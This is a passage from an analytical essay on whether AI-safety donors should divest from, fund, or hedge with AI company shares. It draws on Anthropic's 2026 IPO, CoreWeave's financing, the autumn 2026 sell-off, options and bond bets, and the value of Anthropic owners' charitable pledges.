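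On these assumptions, a donor who buys $10,000 of the cloud company's shares adds about $50 a year to AI spending, while $10,000 of CoreWeave shares adds about $4,200. The argument that a small shareholder can easily donate more than the harm she causes is therefore much weaker for CoreWeave. Someone who wants to slow AI by selling shares would do better to sell CoreWeave first. But the estimate of 42 cents per dollar of shares bought is probably too high, because CoreWeave hardly changed its plans when its share price collapsed in the autumn of 2026.

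### What Anthropic's buyers paid for

Buying newly issued shares funds a company directly. News reports gave different totals for Anthropic's November 2026 offering because they counted different sales. The final figures, before bank fees, come from Anthropic's statement on the closing of the offering (Anthropic 2026). Each share cost $83.

| Sale | Amount | Who got the money |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the original offering | $81.3 billion | Anthropic $79.4 billion, its co-founders $2 billion |
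| Extra shares sold to the banks | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
| Private sale to seven technology companies | $26 billion | Anthropic |
| Total | $119.5 billion | Anthropic $117.6 billion, its co-founders $2 billion |

In its prospectus, Anthropic said it would use the proceeds for general corporate purposes, including computing infrastructure, other capital spending, operating costs, and hiring and keeping staff, according to Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* (2026). Several of these categories could include safety research, but much of the money will probably go to computing. Computing is Anthropic's biggest expense and cost it $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

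Some of the money may return to the companies that supplied it. Google bought shares in the private sale and also sells computing power to Anthropic. If Google invests $1 billion and Anthropic spends it on Google's data centres, the result is much like Google giving Anthropic computing power in exchange for shares. Google might have made such a deal even if Anthropic had never sold shares to the public.

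### If one buyer had stayed away

Hindustan Times reports that investors ordered nearly seven times the number of shares available in the public offering. Investors often order more shares than they want when they expect to get only some of them, so true demand was probably lower. It was still high enough that, as in Alphabet's share sale, if any one buyer had stayed out, someone else would have bought their shares.

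Together, the orders brought Anthropic more money. It had planned to sell 801.4 million new shares at $70 to $78, but sold 956.4 million at $83, not counting the extra shares. That raised about $20 billion more than selling the planned number at the middle of the price range would have. A single buyer had a small chance of tipping the banks towards a higher price or a larger sale.

The multiplier gives a rough value for that chance. If it is 1, an extra $10 million of demand raises the whole company's value by $10 million. Anthropic sold about 8% of itself, so it would get about $800,000 of that, or 8 cents for each dollar of extra demand. This is more than the one cent in the earlier example of a $4 trillion company selling 1%, but much less than the full dollar the buyer appears to give. The banks left many orders unfilled, so the true figure could be lower.

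People who bought on the exchange may also have helped Anthropic raise money. In most large offerings, the banks sell up to about 15% more shares than the company has offered. If the price then falls, they buy those shares back on the exchange, and the company gets nothing extra. If the price doesn't fall, they use an option to buy new shares from the company. Anthropic's banks had used this option in full by 20 November, the day after trading began, which brought in the extra $12.2 billion. Investors who bought on the first day paid other shareholders, but their demand made it easier for the banks to use the option.

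### Whether Anthropic will build more

Anthropic signed its computing agreements before the offering, so the offering didn't cause them. It had enough cash to cover the next 12 months of payments, and it had raised $65 billion privately in May at a valuation of $965 billion. If it had called off the offering, it would probably have tried to raise money privately again.

But such a round might have raised less. In September, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026). By 7 November it had secured $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). This is only weak evidence that private investors had become more cautious, because OpenAI may still raise the rest.

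Buyers in Anthropic's share offering, as a group, seem to have increased what the company can build from about 2028 more than what it will build in 2027. Anthropic has to pay more than $380 billion between late 2027 and 2030, or well over $100 billion a year. Its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year in October 2026, and that has to cover its other costs too. WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) says the company would probably use up its cash quickly if it couldn't raise more soon. The offering lets Anthropic keep some later agreements that it might otherwise have had to postpone or renegotiate, and Anthropic may also sign new ones.

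If Anthropic had cancelled some of its orders, another developer might have taken the computing power. Anthropic would then have built less AI, but the industry as a whole would have built about as much.

### The autumn sell-off

Share prices fell sharply just as Anthropic was preparing its offering. The Nasdaq 100 reached a record on 6 October 2026 and had dropped just over 7% by 26 October, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). On 5 November, Nasdaq shares lost $2.5 trillion in the exchange's worst day for almost two years, according to Hindustan Times' *The Month That Rocked the AI Trade and Rewired Wall Street*. The Standard (2026) reports that the combined value of seven large technology companies fell by more than $4 trillion in about six weeks. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Nasdaq fell another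 5.28% and lost the last of its gains for the year.

Even a fall this large is a poor test of whether share prices affect building, because most of its causes could also have slowed building directly.

| When | What happened | Could it slow building even if share prices stayed the same? |
|---|---|---|
| October | Interest rates on bonds rose | Yes, because companies pay more to borrow |
| 8 October | A newspaper reported that OpenAI's revenue projection was $20 billion below what some investors expected | Yes, because a developer with lower sales can afford less computing |
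| 3 November | Democrats won the midterm elections, and voters backed many local limits on data centres | Yes, through building permits and new laws |
| Second week of November | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned | Probably not by much, if Nvidia kept delivering chips |

Huang's resignation comes closest to a clean test of whether share prices change how much AI gets built, because it lowered the share prices of many AI companies without much weakening their reasons to build. But Nvidia reinstated him about two weeks later and its shares recovered much of their loss, so companies had little time to change plans that take years to carry out.

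Hedge funds made the fall worse because many of them owned the same shares. In the summer, AI hardware companies made up about 40% of the net holdings of Morgan Stanley's hedge fund clients, according to Hindustan Times. When some funds sold, the others lost money and had reason to sell too. This kind of selling is the closest large-scale equivalent to divestment. It could lower prices without any bad news about AI, but nobody knows yet how much of the fall it caused.

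### What CoreWeave did

Lenders quickly turned against the weaker companies. In September, AI-related companies sold $13 billion of high-yield bonds, also called junk bonds, which come from companies with a higher risk of default. That market then practically closed. By 15 October, investors were demanding a yield on one CoreWeave bond more than 10 percentage points above the yield on similar US government bonds.

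On 10 November, CoreWeave said that at such yields it would issue no more unsecured debt, which has no particular assets pledged to repay it, at its parent company until at least 2028. The same day, CoreWeave raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $35–39 billion to $37–39 billion because it expected to install equipment and deliver it to customers sooner, according to dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026). Its shares had lost close to 40% in a month. On the assumption in the earlier table, a fall of that size would cut spending by about 12%, or $4.5 billion, but the middle of the planned range rose by $1 billion.

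CoreWeave could do this because it found cheaper funding elsewhere. Dina reports that the company was arranging a loan backed by customers' contracts at 7% to 7.5%, about half the rate on its junk bonds. CoreWeave also expected about $9 billion in advance payments and deposits from customers within three months. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's chief executive expected such payments, together with hardware partners such as Nvidia, to fund most of the company's spending in 2027.

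The difference in interest rates affects which data centres are worth building. A data centre that earns 12% a year is profitable with a loan at 7.5% but not with a bond at 15%. CoreWeave can get the cheaper loan only if a reliable customer has already agreed to rent the data centre. High borrowing costs should therefore stop speculative projects first, while most projects with customers go ahead. Demand for computing was also strong, with rents for some older chips having risen by 30–50% in a quarter.

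Those customers also need funding. If an AI developer pays CoreWeave in advance with money from its own investors, the need for outside capital moves from CoreWeave to the developer. A closed bond market then matters less as long as investors keep funding developers. If they stopped too, CoreWeave would lose both its advance payments and its access to bonds.

CoreWeave's 2026 spending is also a weak test, because it had ordered most of that equipment before prices fell. Its plans for 2027 and 2028 will be a better test. The company has one other source of money that does depend on its share price, a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares. Selling them all would raise about $1.7 billion at $48.73 each, compared with $4.8 billion at the $137.98 they reached on 6 May.

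### Delayed offerings and larger companies

The Arizona Daily Star reports that other companies put off listing their shares because of the unsettled market. OpenAI had also moved its offering to 2027, but Sam Altman said it did so to deal with safety concerns, according to Business Today. He has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to a lack of demand. Whatever the reason for the delay, it doesn't show that OpenAI will build less, since the company went on raising money privately.

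The largest companies kept looking for money too. Meta was planning its share sale during the sell-off, and SpaceX agreed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers. The sell-off hit chip makers and specialised cloud companies harder than the technology giants, partly because the giants have other businesses and depend less on borrowing. But the cost of insuring the giants' debts against default still reached a record high in October. So far, the falling market seems to have made it harder and more expensive for AI companies to raise money, without stopping many of them. Six weeks is too short to tell whether they will sign fewer contracts for later years.

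Falling share prices can reduce how much a company raises even when its offering succeeds, as Anthropic's did. In August, several of Anthropic's investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion or more, but the final one was about $1.5 trillion. The new shares that Anthropic sold brought in $117.6 billion. They would have brought in about $157 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, and about $86 billion at the $1.1 trillion that some on Wall Street suggested at the worst point of the sell-off. Anthropic could make up any shortfall only by selling more of the company.

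The market was only one reason for the lower valuation. The Arizona Daily Star reports that investors cut their estimates of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, after the company told them more about its finances. Part of the missing $39 billion therefore reflects what investors learned about Anthropic, rather than a market fall that sellers of AI shares could have caused.

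### When expensive capital does harm

Even a donor who managed to make capital more expensive for AI companies might not make AI safer. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found evidence of a similar problem among polluting companies in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023). They compared "green" companies, which emit little greenhouse gas per dollar of sales, with "brown" ones, which emit a lot. Brown companies polluted more when capital became more expensive, while green companies improved only slightly, if at all, when it became cheaper.

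Brown companies emitted about 260 times as much as green ones for the same sales, so the green companies had little left to cut. An insurer, for example, emits almost nothing, so using less electricity in its offices does little for the climate. A cement maker could make a large difference, but it has to pay for new equipment years before it sees the savings. If it is short of cash, it has a reason to keep running its old plant and spend less on controlling pollution.

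An AI developer might behave in the same way. Research on whether a future model could deceive its users may take years to be useful, while a release next month brings in money immediately. A developer that can't raise capital might shorten its tests or accept customers it would have refused. It could also cut safety spending. If it spends $10 billion a year, including $500 million on safety, it can cut its budget by 5% by closing every safety project and still spend as much as before on making its models more capable.

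Total risk depends on how much AI companies build and how risky each unit is. If expensive capital cuts the amount built by 5% but raises the risk per unit by 10%, total risk rises by 4.5%. Total risk would stay the same if the risk per unit rose by about 5.3%. The comparison with pollution is limited because an old cement works can keep using its dirty method, while a developer without money may be unable to train the next dangerous model at all.

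### Would a developer cut safety first?

There is very little direct evidence that a developer short of money would cut safety first, and the study of workplace injuries described earlier only weakly suggests it. At a conference in November 2026, Altman warned that the race between AI developers could encourage them to take too many risks, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026). He knows the industry well, but he was talking about competition, which can be just as intense when money is plentiful.

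Anthropic warns in its prospectus that using AI to speed up its own research could make its models more capable faster than it can develop safeguards, the Arizona Daily Star reports. This suggests that money alone isn't enough for safeguards to keep pace. A richer company can buy more computing for that research, but even if it doubles its spending on both capabilities and safety, it could fall further behind on safety if the extra computing speeds up capabilities work more.

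A developer also has commercial reasons to protect some of its safety work when money is short. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which won't pay for a model that leaks their data or ignores instructions. Safety work that customers can't see, such as research on models that don't exist yet, is probably most at risk.

The best test would be to follow several developers through a shortage of money and record their safety staffing, their spending on safety and how long they test each model. Nobody appears to have done this. The autumn of 2026 wouldn't be much of a test, since Anthropic ended it with far more money than it started with. A smaller developer that failed to raise its next funding round would be more informative.

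Until someone has that evidence, the case for raising every AI company's cost of capital rests partly on a guess about how managers behave under pressure. Hartzmark and Shue's result gives a donor some reason to prefer conditional funding to a general boycott. For example, investors could offer a careless developer money on better terms if it agreed to outside testing. That would give it a reason to spend more on safety when it could least afford to do so on its own.

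## Do AI shares rise when safety money is worth more?

Holding AI shares as a mission hedge works only if a dollar spent on safety does more good when AI advances quickly, and if AI shares rise in that case early enough for the donor to sell them and spend the money. If either condition fails, she takes extra risk without any benefit.

### Whether fast progress makes safety money more useful

As Dickens argued, other researchers have less time to find any given safety idea when AI arrives soon, so paying for one makes more difference. Suppose they have a 20% chance each year of finding the idea. If dangerous AI is ten years away, there is an 11% chance that they won't find it in time. If dangerous AI is two years away, the chance is 64%, so paying for the idea now does about six times as much good. Tallinn likewise thinks the world needs his giving more when AI moves faster.

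But if the project takes three years, the donor's researchers will finish in time only if AI develops slowly, so her money does good only in that case. Hillebrandt had the same worry about oil shares.

Fast progress can also make money useless by leaving safety research too far behind. Dickens considered this possibility and set it aside. Suppose AI goes well only if researchers finish enough work before it arrives, and the amount needed is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 120 units. If other people will finish 100 units, one more raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. If they will finish 50 or 200, one more changes nothing. A donor who expects others to finish 100 units if progress is slow and 50 if it is fast should therefore want more money if progress is slow, while a donor who expects 200 and 100 should want more if it is fast. We can't tell which donor is right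 because nobody knows how much work is enough.

The economist Philip Trammell argues that donors who care about the distant future as much as the present should be willing to invest for a long time, because their money earns interest and can do more later. This assumes that the money will still be able to help later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists who study how AI would affect financial markets, argue that donors who expect AI soon should instead give more now, and perhaps borrow to do it. If there is a 10% chance each year that it will become too late to help, a dollar must grow by about 11% in a year to do as much expected good as a dollar given today. Hedging therefore makes sense only for money that a donor has another reason to keep, such as a shortage of good projects to fund.

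### How long the money can take

In the earlier example of fast and slow progress, the AI basket and the ordinary fund had the same average payout, and a safety dollar was worth 2 in the fast case and 1 in the slow case. Now suppose that in the fast case dangerous AI arrives within four years of the rise in AI shares, with every date equally likely, and that safety work helps only if it is finished before then. The donor has to sell her shares and choose a grant, and the people she funds have to hire staff and do the work. If this takes L years, the chance that they finish in time is 1 − L/4, so a fast-case dollar is worth 2 × (1 − L/4) on average. The hedge beats the fund only if this is more than 1, which means L must be less than two years.

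The table gives the delay that would make the hedge fail for other values of a timely dollar. The last column is for an AI basket that pays $10 less than before in both cases.

| Value of a timely dollar in the fast case | Same average payout as the fund | AI basket pays $10 less |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16 months | Not worth holding even with no delay |
| 2 | 24 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 32 months | 21 months |
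| 10 | 43 months | 40 months |

A new research group could easily take two years to hire people and produce something useful. An existing group can spend money on computing time within weeks, and a campaign for a bill already before a legislature may be over in months. A hedger can also shorten the delay by paying for a small team now and keeping her shares to expand it later.

### AI progress without AI profits

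Even if fast progress makes money more useful, it may not make AI shareholders richer. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), a paper by the same three economists, gives four reasons. If investors expect AI to kill everyone, they have no reason to value its future profits. Developers may have promised to limit their profits or give some of them away, and governments may take the rest. The company that succeeds may not sell shares to the public, or may not exist yet. Someone who saw in the 1960s how important operating systems would become couldn't have bought shares in Microsoft, because it hadn't been founded.

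The last reason is that fast growth raises interest rates. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. Higher rates make future profits worth less today. In a simple model, a share's price is next year's profit divided by the difference between the interest rate and the growth rate. The interest rate is 1% to reflect people's impatience, plus the growth rate divided by a number that measures how willing people are to shift their spending between years. If that number is 0.5 and growth is 2%, the interest rate is 5% and shares cost 33 times next year's profit. If investors expect 5% growth instead, the interest rate rises to 11% and shares cost only 17 times next year's profit.

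If the number is above 1, faster growth raises share prices instead. One sentence in the paper states this rule backwards, though the example that follows it is correct. Economists disagree about the number, and so about whether shares in general would rise. AI shares could still do better than average if AI companies' profits grew faster than the economy.

Competition can also hold profits down. If Google and Microsoft both build systems that can do most office work, each may cut its prices to win customers from the other, leaving customers with most of the benefit. And share prices depend on what investors already expected as well as on progress. If investors expect AI companies' sales to double and sales grow by only 80%, the shares may well fall.

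### Better models and cheaper shares in 2026

In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, describes a small test of how much AI had improved. In April 2025, Chen drafted a finance paper with a series of chatbot prompts and found this "highly impractical". By July 2026, AI agents could turn a page and a half of instructions into a mostly complete paper in about five rounds, though they still struggled with writing and judgement. The improvement was large, but this is one economist's experience with one kind of task.

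The Nasdaq Composite index reached a record on 6 October 2026, 18.7% above its level at the start of the year. By 20 November it was more than 2% below where it started the year, according to CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq’s gains for the year*. A donor who had $10,000 in a fund tracking the index at the start of the year would have had about $11,870 at the peak and less than $9,800 six weeks later, although AI models had not got worse in that time.

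Demand for AI did not collapse either. Reuters' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026) reports that growth at Amazon's cloud business kept accelerating and that Microsoft forecast strong cloud growth. But Singh's *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?* reports that Amazon, Meta and Alphabet each spent more cash than they brought in during the latest quarter. Amazon's shortfall was nearly $35 billion. Alphabet's shares fell 13% in a day after its second quarterly shortfall in a row and weak search revenue. So the heavy spending that speeds up AI was also one reason investors sold.

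Part of the fall was what a hedger should want. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that comments by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman in September made investors worry about a slowdown in AI development. If AI shares fall when development seems likely to slow, they follow the speed of AI to some extent. A slowdown that makes the world safer also means the donor needs the money less. But talk of slowing down might instead give campaigners a short period when governments are willing to agree on rules. Money for advocacy could then be most useful when the donor's shares were down. The other causes of the sell-off, such as debt, interest rates and elections, had much less to do with how quickly AI was improving.

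An investor who expects fast AI progress can also lose her money before it becomes useful for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner became well known in 2024 for an essay that was very optimistic about AI progress, and then started a hedge fund that held $45 billion at its peak. In the summer of 2026 the fund nearly collapsed and had to sell all its listed shares, which left about $10 billion, mostly in private stakes. By the end of September it had bought AI shares again, including more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI chips. Those shares fell 58% in October and another 11% in November, a combined loss of about 63%. The fund may have sold before then, since its filing covers only September. A donor who isn't forced to sell can wait for a recovery, unless safety work needs the money in the meantime.

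### What bond prices suggest

Interest rates might be a clearer sign than share prices of whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. Chow and colleagues argue that expecting either explosive growth or human extinction should push up long-term rates after inflation, because people have less reason to save in both cases. In their model, the 30-year rate is 2.8% if no transformative AI is expected and 5.9% if there is a 45% chance of it by 2043. Raising the chance that this AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The actual rate was 1.6% when they wrote, and they concluded that investors weren't expecting transformative AI soon. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

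The July 2026 update of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measured yields on US government bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some long-term bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. Most of the fall came with 17 releases where forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for AGI closer.

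Those 30 releases came within 38 months, so many of the periods studied around them overlap. Using 15 trading days on each side of a release and adjusting for the number of bonds tested, Andrews and Farboodi found that a result this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calls the size of the effect a puzzle. An earlier version of the estimates implied that model releases in 2023 and 2024 had together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, a large effect given that the average yield was about 4.25%.

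One possible explanation is that investors now expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes such as extinction. Another is that they expect AI's profits to go to wealthy people who save a lot and buy bonds. AI could also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't show which explanation is right.

Economic theory doesn't settle the question either. Maresca (2025) built a model in which people who expect transformative AI push interest rates up. A year later he built another in which the safe interest rate falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the second model, the extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20% a year.

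Investors seem to respond to AI news within weeks, long before the technology has changed the economy, which is useful for a hedger to know. But Andrews and Farboodi studied bonds, because share prices depend on both expected profits and the interest rate, so their result doesn't show whether AI shares rise when AGI seems closer.

### What the insurance costs

Hedging with AI shares may be expensive, because other investors want the same protection. In Chen's model, ordinary households fear a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce that takes away much of their income. If it happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the households' share halves, so they consume 25% less. Listed AI companies gain, and pay 32% of all dividends, up from 15%. Households therefore buy AI shares as insurance, but they can't insure themselves fully because founders and early investors own much of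 the industry privately.

If the chance of a singularity is 1% a year, investors pay 26.5 times yearly dividends for AI shares and 13.3 times for other shares. At 0.5%, they pay 15.5 and 11.1 times. The gap narrows if the singularity might kill everyone, because no one would be alive to receive the dividends.

AI generated this paper, apart from Chen's preface and an appendix about the process. Chen corrected a few errors by hand and warns that one result, on whether households would want to block AI development, is wrong as written. The price ratios come from a different part of the paper, and solving the equations in that part again gives the same numbers. But the inputs are assumptions rather than estimates. According to the paper, the Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits the model, though growing profits explain some of the difference.

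The same equations give the cost to a donor. The table shows what $100 becomes after a year if a singularity has a 1% chance of happening and never kills everyone.

| | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| No singularity | $105.85 | $109.69 |
| Singularity | $252 | $132 |
| Average | $107.31 | $109.91 |

The donor gives up $2.60 a year on average in return for an extra $120 if the singularity comes. This is worth it only if a safety dollar then does more than 3.2 times as much good as in an ordinary year. The figure comes from the households. In the model, losing a quarter of their consumption makes a dollar 3.2 times as valuable to them, and they bid up the price of AI shares accordingly. A donor whose money becomes only twice as useful would be overpaying and should buy other shares instead. If the chance of a singularity is 0.5%, the hedge costs about $1.80 a year for each $100,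 which is all of the 1.8% annual benefit in the illustration from *When to diversify?*

The $252 also arrives with the singularity, which may be too late for safety work. However, the shares would rise earlier if investors came to think a singularity was more likely. If they raised their estimate of its annual probability from 0.5% to 1%, AI shares would gain 71% and other shares 20%. If they also came to think that a singularity had a 20% chance of causing extinction, AI shares would gain only 32%. A donor who already owned AI shares could sell them after such a rise and spend the money on safety work before the singularity.

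### Other ways to hedge

A donor who wants a hedge doesn't have to buy a basket of AI developers.

| Hedge | When it pays most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Developers buy more chips, whichever developer is winning | Sales fall if customers run short of money |
| Call options | AI shares rise a long way before a fixed date | They expire worthless if the rise comes later |
| Bets on higher interest rates | Investors start to expect a boom or extinction | Rates may fall instead |
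| Private stakes | An unlisted developer wins | They are hard to sell, and buying new shares funds the developer |

Choosing the wrong chip maker can be costly. Singh reports that in late October 2026, Intel fell 29% after forecasting weak sales, while Nvidia fell 4.2%. A fund of many chip makers avoids that problem, but in Dickens's older data, such a fund followed AI progress hardly better than the S&P 500 did.

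A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a fixed date. Suppose a share costs $100, and a donor pays $4 for the right to buy it at $150 within a year. If the price triples, she makes $150 on the option before its cost, so $2,000 spent on such options would bring in $75,000. The options break even financially if the chance of tripling is about 1 in 38 each year. If a safety dollar would then do twice as much good, a chance of 1 in 75 is enough to justify buying them. She can keep the rest of her money in a diversified fund and never faces a margin call. But if she spends $2,000 every year and fast progress comes in the fifth, she will already have spent $8,000 on options that expired. Options also cost more when investors are nervous. The VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect American shares to be, rose 86% in the week to 20 November, according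 to CNN.

A donor can bet on higher interest rates by shorting long-term government bonds, whose prices fall when rates rise. Chow and colleagues mention a bond fund that would lose about 60% if rates rose by three percentage points, so a $10,000 short position would gain $6,000. The bet's advantage over AI shares is that, in their model, it pays whether investors start to expect a boom or a catastrophe. It would pay nothing if AI took over before investors noticed anything, a risk Chow and colleagues accept. The evidence from model releases is a bigger problem. If yields fall by 0.1 percentage points around a typical release, the same short position loses about $200 each time.

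A donor might hold AI shares and a short position in bonds so that one gains when the other loses. On 15 October 2026, AI shares fell because investors feared rising interest rates, according to CNA's *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (2026). Higher rates would have helped the short position. But on 20 November, frightened investors sold technology shares and bought government bonds, so the donor would have lost on both.

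Private stakes offer the most direct exposure to unlisted AI developers, and in Chen's model they are the protection households most need but can't buy. A donor who is offered one should first check how soon she could sell it. Tallinn's experience with Anthropic suggests that the gains can be very large but take years to turn into grants.

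## How much safety funding already depends on AI shares

In 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned that a crash in AI shares would hurt AI safety. Many of the field's donors had wealth that rose and fell with those shares, including an old holding in Meta and stakes in Anthropic. If that wealth halved, charities would have to cut projects. People who had warned about powerful AI would look as if they had fallen for another bubble, and it would be harder to get politicians to act for some years. These setbacks would damage morale, leading to infighting and more bad press.

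He expected a milder version of what followed the 2022 crypto crash. A crash would probably also mean AI was advancing more slowly, so donors would lose money when they needed it less, as a mission hedger intends. But he pointed out that shares could crash while AI kept improving, perhaps just because sales failed to double in a year. He still kept about half of his own share investments in AI companies.

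The sell-off of autumn 2026 partly tested Todd's prediction that political urgency would fall with share prices. Urgency didn't fall, since fear of stricter regulation was one of the reasons investors sold. But the sell-off didn't make AI look overhyped, and the prediction may still hold for a crash that does.

His point about donors matters more now, because Anthropic's founders and staff have since promised to give away a large part of the company.

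### What Anthropic's owners have promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, according to KSL. Employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic matches what they give, three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. About half of employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company has also set up the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which is to hold 5% of its shares.

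UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* repeats TechCrunch's estimates for the fund, the staff pledges and the match, all based on a price of about $95. The table recalculates them at $83 to make them comparable with the founders' pledge.

| Source | Worth at $83 a share | How firm it is | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Voluntary, and the founders can withdraw it | Charities the founders choose |
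| Employees' pledges | About $20 billion | Depends on staff keeping their word | Charities the employees choose |
| Company match | About $46 billion | Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares | The same charities |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $71 billion | Anthropic owns and controls the fund | "Public good", including help for workers |

These add up to about $250 billion, or a sixth of the company. In October, before the offering, Anthropic estimated a higher figure, roughly 20% of its shares.

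The founders' pledges are the largest promise but also one of the weakest. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that they are voluntary and revocable. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The company's match is firmer because the reserved shares cover obligations for pledges that staff made before 30 September. But some of the gifts will go into donor-advised funds, where the money can stay for years before a working charity receives it.

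The Public Benefit Fund is a company owned by Anthropic, not an independent foundation. In October, the plan still needed shareholders' approval (Sultan and Shah, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*). If the board agrees, the fund can receive another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by half, first at $124.50 a share. With those shares, the fund's holding would be worth about $148 billion, more than twice its value at $83 a share, after only a 50% rise in the share price. The holding would therefore grow faster than an ordinary one in a boom, but it would still lose half its value if the share price halved.

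### When the shares can reach a charity

Most of this money can't fund anyone yet. Existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for a set period after an offering, called a lock-up. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. For the founders, it generally lasts until shortly after the company's results for the third quarter of 2027 or for 365 days, whichever comes first. They may transfer up to 29% of their holdings earlier, after the first-quarter results or 180 days, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which draws on the prospectus. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) gives 17 May 2027 as the latest date for that step. At $83 a share, the 29% would be worth about $41 billion.

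Some holders of more than 0.5% of the company also face restrictions for up to a year. Tallinn, with about 1.15%, may be one of them.

Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. These rules keep an employee who plans to donate from selling in a panic, but also from selling quickly if an accident or a sudden advance makes safety work urgent. She could prepare by selling some shares early and keeping the cash in a donor-advised fund.

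### How much of it is for safety

The founders have pledged to give to charity in general, and it is unclear how much will go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study AI's effect on workers. The fund can't use its shares to pay for lobbying or political giving in any country, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. It therefore can't use them to fund much of the advocacy that Dickens now considers most neglected.

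Anthropic's links with effective altruism make large safety grants more likely. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have publicly promised to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities, and that nearly 30 employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco. TechCrunch's interviews also suggest that much of the staff's money will go to AI safety research and groups linked with the movement. But effective altruists also fund global health and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to those causes, AI safety and the movement itself. In July, it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mostly funds global health, to $1 billion.

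AI companies also pay for safety work out of their revenue. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation of AI models. This funding doesn't depend directly on share prices, but a slump in AI sales would threaten both.

### What a fall in the price would do

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and reached $115.10 that day. They fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $91.88 two days later, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). The table revalues the founders' pledge at each of those prices and at half the last one. The final column assumes that the founders will give a tenth of the pledge to AI safety, which they haven't promised, and spreads that amount evenly over ten years.

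| Share price | Founders' pledge | Safety grants per year |
|---|---|---|
| $115.10 (high) | $155 billion | $1.55 billion |
| $91.88 (close on 27 November) | $124 billion | $1.24 billion |
| $83 (offering price) | $112 billion | $1.12 billion |
| $73.85 (low) | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| $45.94 (after a 50% fall) | $62 billion | $620 million |

The pledge's value fell by about $56 billion from its high to its low in less than a week. Tallinn estimates that current safety spending is at most $1 billion a year, so the loss equaled at least 56 years of spending at the current rate. It was also more than a thousand times the $41 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund granted in 2024.

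Even after a 50% fall, the founders' grants in this example would raise today's spending by more than half. A crash in 2027 could therefore leave AI safety with more money than it has now. It would most harm groups that had hired staff or signed leases expecting even more. Some charities in other fields are already preparing for the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment to supply many more of them with mobile phones, but its president told the Associated Press he still doesn't know exactly what will happen.

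If only 1% of the pledge goes to safety, that is $124 million a year at a price of $91.88, and $62 million after a 50% fall. Most safety funding would then still come from today's donors. Several of the largest, including Tallinn, are also exposed to AI shares.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

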